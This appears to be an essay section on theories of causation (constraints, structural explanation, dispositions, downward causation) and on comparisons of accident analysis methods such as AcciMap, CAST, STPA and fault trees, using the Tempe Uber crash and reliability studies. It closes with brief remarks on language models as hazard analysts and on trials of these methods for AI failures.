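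Some constraints are not causes. Marc Lange's *Explanations by Constraint Not Just in Physics* uses the word "constraint" for principles that limit what kinds of causes there could have been, and that would still have held if the ordinary laws of nature had been different. In one of its examples, a mother cannot divide 23 strawberries equally among three children. Similarly, a hospital with three night nurses cannot put one on each of four wards. The number of nurses is a cause of the unwatched ward, but the arithmetic is not, because nobody can intervene on it. An investigator who recognises this will not recommend a better rota, since no rota would let three nurses cover all four wards.

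### One A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs

*The Structures of Social Structural Explanations* defines a structural explanation as one that explains what something does, or what limits it, by describing a larger whole it belongs to. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful exam and gets the A because hers is the best. If other students had written thoughtful exams too, the teacher would still have given only one A.

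The same reasoning applies to accidents. Suppose the monitors on a hospital ward sound 100 alarms a night, and the staff have time to answer 80. A nurse misses one, and a patient dies who would have lived if she had answered it, so her omission passes the but-for test. But answering it would have left her no time for another alarm, and 20 would still have gone unanswered. Staffing explains why the ward misses 20 alarms a night, and the nurses' choices explain which ones. An investigator who compares this nurse only with a more attentive one will recommend training, which will not reduce the number of missed alarms unless it also saves time.

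Sally Haslanger applied structural explanation to society in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2015). In one of her examples, a couple with equal abilities and an equal say have a baby and cannot afford childcare. Women earn less than men where they live, so the woman gives up her job. Her preferences explain this poorly, because the man would probably have stayed at home if men had earned less than women. Ross (2021), in *What is social structural explanation?*, argues that social structures can explain behaviour by acting as causal constraints. If so, some structural explanations are causal explanations of an unusually broad kind.

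*The Structures of Social Structural Explanations* argues that structural explanations should be more local than Haslanger's. For this couple, a local explanation might cover wages and childcare costs but leave out the wider system that keeps women's wages low. Investigators have a practical reason to start locally, because a wage or a staffing level is easier to check than a whole social system.

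Smart and Kasirzadeh apply structural explanation to the racially biased health-care model discussed earlier, which used cost as a measure of need. Care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An interpretability tool that ranks a model's inputs would probably show that cost was important, but it would not show why cost is a bad measure of illness, because the reason is Black patients' poorer access to care, which is outside the model.

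Both explanations pass the but-for test. A better measure of need would have reduced the bias, and so would equal access to care. Developers can change the measure much sooner, but an invented example in the same paper suggests that the structural explanation is still useful to them. In the example, a hiring model deducts 0.1 points for each year of a career gap. Forty percent of the women have gaps, which average 2.5 years, and 10 percent of the men have gaps, which average one year. The deduction averages 0.1 points per woman and 0.01 per man. Smart and Kasirzadeh explain the difference by the expectation that women will do most of the childcare. Their four suggested remedies change the model, its training data and how the company uses its scores, but not that expectation. The company would have little reason to make these changes if it believed that career gaps showed a lack of ability.

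### Causes and ingredients

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann warned in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) that some relations that look causal are constitutive, meaning that one thing partly consists of the other. Researchers who study fairness often draw a causal graph with an arrow from an applicant's sex to, for example, the university department the applicant chooses, and ask what a model would have decided if the applicant's sex alone had been different. This assumes that sex and its supposed effects are separate things. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that, as a social category, sex partly consists of the roles and expectations that the graph treats as its effects, so nobody can change sex while holding those roles and expectations fixed. Dobbe adds that constitutive relations have no clear order in time, so they do not fit into a chain of events.

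Their warning applies to the NTSB's claim that Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight resulted from its safety culture. If Uber could not have had a good safety culture while assessing risks badly and hardly ever checking on its operators, then those failures were part of the culture, and the culture could not have caused them. Citing the culture would then summarise the failures without explaining them, and recommending that Uber improve it would add nothing to a list of specific improvements.

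Investigators can make a causal claim about culture if they measure it separately from the conduct it is meant to explain. They could, for example, use the previous year's staff survey to see whether employees thought managers rewarded caution, then examine whether supervisors' later conduct followed from those beliefs. An activity can also be part of the culture now and a cause of it later. For instance, if supervisors ignore the videos this year, new operators may learn that nobody cares.

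### Tendencies and what holds them back

In *Getting Causes from Powers* (2011), Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum argue that causes tend towards their effects without guaranteeing them. Striking a match only disposes it to light, because a gust of wind can prevent the flame. If striking it guaranteed a flame, it would do so whatever else was added. They think this is true of all causes, including those that nothing has yet counteracted. Mill had already suggested stating causal laws as tendencies for a similar reason.

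Mackie could answer that the complete set of conditions includes the absence of wind and does guarantee a flame. But the list of things that must be absent may never end. The disagreement makes little practical difference to an investigator, since nobody can write out the complete set anyway.

Mumford and Anjum draw causes as arrows that push towards an effect or away from it, and the effect occurs if the total passes a threshold. Suppose staff at two pharmacies skip a safety check whenever the total reaches 5:

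| | Pharmacy A | Pharmacy B |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure, towards skipping | 2 | 9 |
| Supervisor's reminders, against skipping | −1 | −8 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |
| Total if the supervisor leaves | 2 | 9 |

Neither pharmacy has ever skipped a check, so the observed frequency of skipping is zero at both. But if the supervisors leave, Pharmacy A will continue to check and Pharmacy B will stop. The frequency reflects only the balance of the tendencies, not how strong each one is or how far their total is above the threshold. Once staff at Pharmacy B skip every check, more time pressure cannot raise the probability of skipping, but it will make the habit harder to reverse.

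This improves on probabilities alone, but a structural causal model can represent the same difference, because it shows what happens when somebody removes the reminders. Adding up arrows can also mislead, because tendencies can interact. In the earlier hospital example, three variations together delayed the scan report by far more than the sum of their separate delays. An analyst who simply adds tendencies up will underestimate some risks.

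The dispositional view would still change what investigators record. They would list the factors that had been preventing the accident, and whether any had recently weakened, as well as those that pushed towards it. They would also treat near misses as evidence. For example, the Tempe operator's long look down on the previous lap would not appear in a chain of events leading to the crash, but that look shows that the tendency was already there.

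### Does a company act on its own employees?

Juarrero also claims that wholes act on their parts, an idea philosophers call downward causation. A beehive can do much more than a single bee, but worker bees lose the ability to reproduce when they become part of a hive. Investigators make a similar claim if they write that a company's culture made one of its operators careless.

Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument is the best-known objection. Kim was mainly concerned with whether the mind can act on the body, but the argument can also be applied to a traffic jam:

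1. A traffic jam consists of cars and drivers in a certain arrangement.
2. When a driver in the jam brakes, the car ahead and the driver's reaction to it are enough to cause the braking.
3. An event does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases such as two assassins who both hit their target.
4. So if the jam is something over and above the cars and drivers, there is nothing left for it to cause.

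The but-for test gives a different answer. Suppose the car ahead is a Toyota. Without it, the driver would have braked for the next car in the queue, but without the jam the driver would not have braked. The braking therefore depends on the jam and not on the Toyota. Kim could reply that "the jam" is only a convenient name for many possible arrangements of cars. A traffic engineer still needs that name, because removing the Toyota would not prevent the braking.

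Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, accept that changes in a whole go together with changes in its parts, but deny that the whole causes the changes in its parts. They argue that a cause and its effect must be distinct, and a whole is not distinct from its parts. When Hal starts playing tennis, his cells begin to use more glucose. Nerve signals make his muscles contract, the contractions use up stored energy, and the products of that reaction speed up the breakdown of glucose. Each step is ordinary causation among the parts. The nerve signals and contractions do not result from playing tennis, because they are part of what playing tennis is. Craver and Bechtel call this combination of causation among parts and the part-whole relation a "mechanistically mediated effect".

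An investigator can translate claims about companies in the same way. "Uber's culture made the operator inattentive" becomes three claims about people: supervisors rarely looked at the inward-facing video, the operator learned that nobody was checking, and she watched television while driving. The supervisors' conduct is part of the culture. The translation also reveals a gap in the evidence, because the second claim is a guess that somebody needs to check, which was not apparent from the original sentence.

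Many influences that look like downward causation need no reinterpretation. A regulator has authority over a company, but the company is not part of the regulator, so one can affect the other in the ordinary way. Craver and Bechtel make the same point about a general killed by a virus, which is far smaller than she is but is not one of her parts.

Amin objects that a whole can consist of its parts and also constrain them. Amin's example is a study that compared the brain's actual network of connections with a randomised version and found that the actual one needed less energy to move between states of activity. Amin counts the network as a higher-level cause of what happens at lower levels. But Amin also accepts Ross's condition that a constraint is external to the process it limits. If the network is external to the activity, it does not consist of that activity, and Craver and Bechtel could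 accept it as an ordinary cause. They could also accept a company's pay scheme as an ordinary cause of an employee's conduct, because the scheme is separate enough from the conduct to influence it.

What belongs to a whole is not always obvious. Bechtel (2016), in *Explicating Top-Down Causation Using Networks and Dynamics*, conceded that the earlier account had not specified this well enough and proposed using modules in networks to identify higher-level mechanisms. An investigator has a similar problem in deciding whether contractors count as part of a company, since they may work in its control room every day without being its employees.

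### Does "cause" mean the same thing to everyone?

Causal pluralists think that "cause" names more than one relation. Hall's distinction between production and dependence is one form of pluralism. Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues (2026), in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains*, propose another, in which the meaning varies from one science to the next. They argue that these uses share a purpose, which is to describe the mechanisms behind the changes that matter most in each field.

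They think the strength of a causal claim depends on how well a field's models match those mechanisms. In physics and engineering, equations can describe the whole causal system. Living things exchange matter and energy with their surroundings and work on several scales at once, so biologists' models are less complete. Social scientists have no faithful model of a human being. The less complete the models, the more kinds of independent evidence researchers need before they can be confident about a cause.

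Kungurtsev and colleagues mainly criticize causal machine learning, which includes programs that infer causal graphs from statistical patterns in data. These programs test whether variables are independent once other variables are taken into account. The researchers could not find a paper on real data whose graph passed all of these tests. The methods also usually assume that no unmeasured factor affects two of the measured variables, which is rarely true outside a laboratory. The researchers still consider the methods useful for statistics, but not as proof of causation.

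Investigators should state what kind of evidence supports each causal claim. In the Tempe crash, the claim that Volvo's braking would have helped rests on simulations and a track test. The claim that the job made the operator complacent needs several kinds of evidence, such as the video, the behaviour of other operators and experiments on people who monitor machines. A report that lists both causes in the same way makes them look equally certain.

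This is good advice about evidence, but it does not require "cause" to have a different meaning in each field. An accident often involves several fields. Uber's managers removed the second operator, nobody was watching the road, the vehicle did not brake in time, and the impact killed the woman. If the word changed its meaning at each step, it would be hard to say in what sense the managers' decision contributed to her death. The but-for test applies to the whole path, from the staffing decision to the injuries.

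Kungurtsev and colleagues are also too pessimistic when they write that no statistical finding or theoretical model can provide strong evidence for a cause in the social sciences. A company could randomly assign one or two operators to each test vehicle and compare how often the operators looked at their phones. It could find out whether the second operator made a difference without modeling anyone's mind, although the result might not hold for another company or for the same one a few years later.

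## Do the newer methods explain accidents better than the older ones?

Supporters of AcciMaps, STAMP and FRAM say these methods find causes that fault trees and timelines miss. But *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) identified only three earlier studies that had assessed how consistent or accurate such methods are. Much of the other evidence is expert opinion.

### Eight analyses of the Tempe crash

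In 2019 Britain had permanent investigators for air, rail and sea accidents but not for road crashes, which killed about 1,700 people a year. Stanton and three colleagues wanted to recommend a method that a road investigation body could use, so they tried eight on the Tempe crash. Besides AcciMap, CAST, FRAM and a fault tree, they used:

- a bow-tie diagram, which has a hazardous event in the middle, threats on the left and consequences on the right
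- STEP, a timeline with a separate row for each person or object
- HFACS, a set of categories for failures, based on the Swiss cheese model
- EAST, which Stanton helped to develop and which maps tasks, people and information as networks and marks the points that failed

All eight analyses include the disabled braking, the operator's inattention and the woman's choice of crossing place, but they differ in what else they include. The STEP timeline has rows for the smartphone and the road sign but none for Uber's managers. The HFACS analysis classes the operator's phone use as a "routine violation", whereas the fault tree links it to eight-hour shifts, working alone and complacency. Only the AcciMap and the CAST analysis include the lack of standards for testing automated vehicles.

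The researchers then scored the methods. They asked how many of six system levels each one covers, from equipment up to government, and how many of seven principles of accident causation it can represent. They took these principles from Rasmussen's work. They also rated methodological qualities, such as evidence of reliability, and practical ones, such as ease of use. These are some of the results:

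| Method | Levels covered (of 6) | Principles covered (of 7) | Evidence of reliability | Ease of use | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 6 | 6 | Medium | High | Short |
| CAST | 6 | 5 | Not rated | Low | Long |
| EAST | 5 | 5 | Not rated | Medium | Medium |
| Fault tree | 4 | 5 | High | Medium | Medium |
| HFACS | 4 | 5 | Medium | High | Medium |
| STEP | 4 | 5 | Not rated | High | Medium |
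| FRAM | 4 | 3 | Not rated | Low | Long |
| Bow-tie | 3 | 4 | Not rated | Medium | Medium |

Stanton and his colleagues recommended AcciMap, together with an Actor Map, because it came first or joint first on every set of criteria. They also hoped that a national body could combine the charts from many crashes to see which factors recur.

These scores are the researchers' own judgements. As they acknowledged, the AcciMap predictably did well on Rasmussen's principles because he also invented the method. The same team produced all eight analyses from the same few documents, so what it noticed while using one method could have influenced its analyses with the others. The comparison is therefore good evidence of what each method can represent, but weaker evidence of what a new investigator would discover by using it.

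Other experts have scored the methods very differently. In *Safety Risk Management Methodologies*, a panel at ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, assessed seven methods against seven principles that also come from Rasmussen. Only STPA and FRAM satisfied all seven, although Stanton's team had given FRAM the lowest score of the eight methods it assessed. This may be because Stanton's team scored what a method explicitly guides the analyst to do. A FRAM analyst can include a regulator, for example, but the method doesn't prompt the analyst to do so.

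The choice of criteria also matters. In *Application of A Fuzzy Multi-Criteria Decision Model for Accident Analysis Method Selecting*, a safety expert in the oil industry weighted the criteria and students scored the methods. The expert gave the most weight to finding causes at several levels and the least to providing a solution. An investigator whose job is to prevent the next accident might reasonably reverse that order.

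### Do two analysts find the same causes?

If two competent analysts use the same method on the same accident and reach different conclusions, at least some of those conclusions come from the analyst. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four studies of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The two STAMP analyses shared 65 percent of their causal factors, and the two AcciMaps shared 38 percent. The overlap between the two methods was only 8 percent.

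Filho and colleagues treated that last figure as a measure of validity, but it doesn't show which method was right, or whether either was. Two methods could produce findings that overlap little because each describes a different part of a large disaster. There were also only two analyses per method, so the gap between 65 and 38 percent may reflect differences between the analysts.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* describes a much larger experiment, which also used the Tempe crash. Thirty people who worked in safety or human factors analysed the crash with AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that starts from a network of tasks. They spent an hour on each method, then repeated all three analyses four weeks later. To compare analysts with one another, the researchers used the second-round results from ten of the more experienced participants.

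The main measure of agreement between two analyses is a correlation:

MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

H is the number of available options chosen in both analyses, FA the number chosen only in the first, M the number chosen only in the second, and CR the number chosen in neither. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship. The researchers regarded 0.8 as strong.

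| | AcciMap | CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same analyst, four weeks apart | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Different analysts | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

Participants in the AcciMap study agreed fairly well about which level of the system each factor belonged to, but not about the arrows between factors. Typically, only 27 percent of the arrows in one person's chart also appeared in another's. When people repeated their own analysis, they reproduced 36 percent of their arrows on average. The arrows are the causal claims, so an AcciMap is least reliable where it is supposed to explain the accident. This is also a problem for the plan to combine charts from many crashes, since an arrow that appears in many charts might reflect only the habits of whoever drew them.

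CAST was significantly more consistent between analysts than AcciMap, and the study suggests it for practitioners who work alone or in small teams. But the test conditions favoured CAST. Its users had 17 factors to place, compared with 37 for AcciMap, and they classified each factor instead of drawing arrows. They also received a finished control structure, which an investigator would normally have to draw.

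Every participant also received a list of the contributing factors, so the experiment did not test whether a method helps people discover causes. Agreement would probably have been lower if it had. But most participants had little experience with the methods, and a real investigation lasts much longer than an hour. Practice might improve agreement, as might a test for each arrow, such as the but-for question used in Ladkin's Why-Because Analysis.

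### Matching an expert, alone or in a group

Because analysts can agree with each other and all be wrong, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) compared people's results with an expert analysis. AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet performed about equally, and none reached a satisfactory level. In a test against two other methods for finding risks in advance, STPA listed the most risks, but its reliability and accuracy were only weak to moderate, and the three methods did not differ significantly.

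An expert's analysis is still an opinion about what caused the accident, so these scores measure how well people reproduce that opinion. If the expert missed something, a participant who found it would lose marks.

Combining several people's work may help. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* reports that individuals using the Net-HARMS risk assessment method did poorly against an expert standard, but their pooled results were significantly better. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that pooling unreliable analyses collects false alarms as well as correct findings.

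Both can be right, depending on how people pool. Suppose each analyst has a 40 percent chance of finding any real factor and a 10 percent chance of including any wrong one, and five analysts work independently:

| Which factors to keep | Real factors found | Wrong factors included |
|---|---|---|
| Those one analyst lists | 40% | 10% |
| Those any of the five lists | 92% | 41% |
| Those at least two of the five list | 66% | 8% |

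Keeping everything the five analysts find produces a long list with many errors, while requiring two votes improves on a single analyst in both columns. The gain would be smaller if all five had the same training and blind spots. An organisation that can afford only one analyst may do better to have a second person check that analyst's arrows.

### STPA against fault trees

The methods tested so far mostly explain past accidents. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) instead compared three ways of finding hazards in advance. Researchers trained 21 students at the University of Stuttgart in STPA, fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts work out how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. The students used the methods to identify safety requirements for software.

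STPA was the most effective, followed by FMEA and then fault trees. It also took the most time, while the other two took about the same. The students might have found more with STPA partly because they worked longer. A fairer test would give every group the same number of hours. STPA also suits software particularly well, because analysts use FMEA to look for things that fail, and software can cause harm without failing.

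Leveson and Thomas make stronger claims in their *STPA Handbook*. They write that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more, often ones that involved software or in which nothing failed. They also say that STPA took much less time, the opposite of the Stuttgart result. Both results could be true if experienced engineers need far less time than students, or if a fault tree for a large system takes much longer than one for a classroom exercise.

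They also mention cases where the analysts did not know that an accident had already happened, and only STPA found its cause. This is a much better test than counting scenarios, because the real accident shows that at least one item on the list mattered. But the test should also account for the length of the list. A method that names 500 scenarios is more likely to include the right one than a method that names 50, but it also leaves engineers with 499 others to deal with.

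Of these studies, Stanton's comes closest to directly comparing the methods on a system with learned components, since it covers a vehicle that had to recognise a pedestrian. Diemert and Weber, and later Rismani and colleagues, examined whether analysts can use STPA on adaptive and AI systems, not whether it works better than a fault tree. An engineer can put "the classifier mislabels a pedestrian" into a fault tree and attach a measured error rate. It is harder to represent conditions that make several errors more likely at once, such as the heavy traffic in Gansch and colleagues' example.

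### Language models as analysts

Language models could greatly reduce the work the slower methods require. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe free software they built that uses language models to complete parts of an STPA analysis. They tested it on real analyses by engineers and researchers, and report that the models completed the tasks with high accuracy.

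This is useful evidence that a model can save engineers work. But a model that reproduces a human analysis will also reproduce its omissions. If that analysis is public, it may also have been in the model's training data. A harder test would use a new system and compare the model's list with the incidents that later occurred.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* suggests that language models could propose links between factors, the task its participants found hardest. Researchers could easily measure a model's consistency by asking it to analyse the same accident a hundred times. High consistency would not show that the analyses are correct, because a model can make the same mistake every time. The "self-validating" hazard analysis proposed in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) could have the same problem if one model both writes and reviews the analysis, because it may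 overlook the same hazard twice.

### Why investigators keep the simpler methods

In *Examining the Systemic Accident Analysis Research-Practice Gap*, Underwood (2013) studied the gap between the methods researchers recommend and those investigators use. *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* calls the gap "alleged" but treats it as a serious challenge. Fault trees were by far the most cited of the eight methods Stanton's team compared, though they are also the oldest.

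Difficulty explains part of this. Stanton's team rated CAST and FRAM as slow and hard to use, and said that FRAM diagrams were hard to interpret. An investigator with many open cases has good reason to choose a faster method. But the team rated AcciMap as quick, easy and simple to learn, so difficulty cannot be the only reason. Investigators also have to follow manuals, and their colleagues expect a familiar kind of report.

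Investigators may lose less by staying with an older model than its critics suggest. In *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2013) analysed the Grayrigg train derailment in England with AcciMap, STAMP and a model that Australian transport investigators based on the Swiss cheese model. They found that all three could support a systems approach, and concluded that the Swiss cheese model was still viable. STAMP expressed systems theory more clearly, but the other two presented findings more concisely, which matters to managers who have to act on them.

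### Ale and Slater's objection

Ale and Slater (2023), in *Complexity for complexity*, doubt that more sophisticated models will improve decisions. People build a model of a complicated system because they cannot understand the system directly. As the model becomes more realistic, it becomes as hard to understand as the system, and people may then need a simpler model to explain the first one.

Realism also makes failures harder to find, because a faithful simulation of a safe system will fail as rarely as the system itself. Ale and Slater accept that a computer can run a model much faster than real time and so reveal an accident before it happens. But this helps only if people can work out why the simulated accident happened.

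Ale and Slater also argue that decision-makers often ignore warnings that need no advanced model. Flammable cladding had spread earlier fires before it contributed to 72 deaths at Grenfell Tower in London. Boeing's 737 MAX was vulnerable to a single point of failure, which engineers have long known to avoid, and 346 people died in two crashes. Ale and Slater say that senior managers knew about such violations, and ask why anyone would act on a subtle warning from a complicated model after ignoring an obvious one.

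They add that organisations can dismiss any kind of finding. People object to a definite cause by saying that the world is more complicated than that, but if investigators describe a complex system instead, nobody in particular has to change anything. An AcciMap with 39 factors could easily have that effect, especially if every organisation on it can blame the others.

These are good reasons to give decision-makers a short list of actions along with the diagram, but weaker reasons to return to simpler methods. Managers ignored simple warnings in Ale and Slater's own examples, so simplicity did not solve the problem. Their examples are also all disasters, which leaves out cases where someone heeded a warning and prevented one. If managers knew about a hazard and accepted it, investigators are more likely to find out why with a method that includes managers, budgets and regulators. Ale and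 Slater suggest extending models to decision-makers and the financial pressures on them. They also see FRAM as a possible way to represent how complex systems behave, so they mainly object to expecting a better model to change decisions by itself.

### Fewer accidents or longer lists?

The comparisons above counted levels, factors, requirements and agreements, but none measured whether accidents became rarer. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) reviewed published uses of AcciMap, HFACS, STAMP and FRAM from 1990 to 2018. Such a review can show which factors analysts report, but not whether their recommendations prevented accidents.

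A large company could test this by randomly choosing some of its sites to investigate incidents with CAST while the rest keep their usual method, then comparing accidents over the following years. But serious accidents are rare. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction at the usual significance level, the company would need enough sites and years to expect about 350 accidents in the group keeping its usual method. With one accident per site per year, this would take 70 sites in each group for five years, and crashes are too rare for an airline to run such a trial on them.

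Some evidence comes from whole safety programmes, such as the US Navy's submarine programme, SUBSAFE, which Leveson has used as an example of success. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since the programme began in 1963, it has lost one, the Scorpion, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Submarines and their crews' training also changed a great deal over the same period, which may explain part of the difference. SUBSAFE started decades before STAMP existed, so its record supports controlling hazards strictly, but not any particular way of analysing them.

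Companies could count smaller incidents to get more data, but reports of near misses are a poor measure of safety. As Ale and Slater note, people may hide near misses if they expect punishment, or invent them if the company rewards reports. A company that adopts a new method and encourages people to speak up may therefore receive more reports even as it becomes safer. Events that equipment records automatically, such as emergency braking, partly avoid this problem.

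AI developers are in a better position to run such a trial than airlines. A widely used chatbot or coding agent can produce hundreds of minor failures in a week, and automatic logs record many of them. A developer could group these failures by type, randomly assign each type to one of two teams, have one team use CAST and the other the developer's normal review, and count how often each type returned after the fix. If both teams worked on the same type, one team's fix could prevent failures assigned to the other. The result would apply directly only to minor failures, since a method that is good at preventing wrong answers might still fail to prevent a rare catastrophe.
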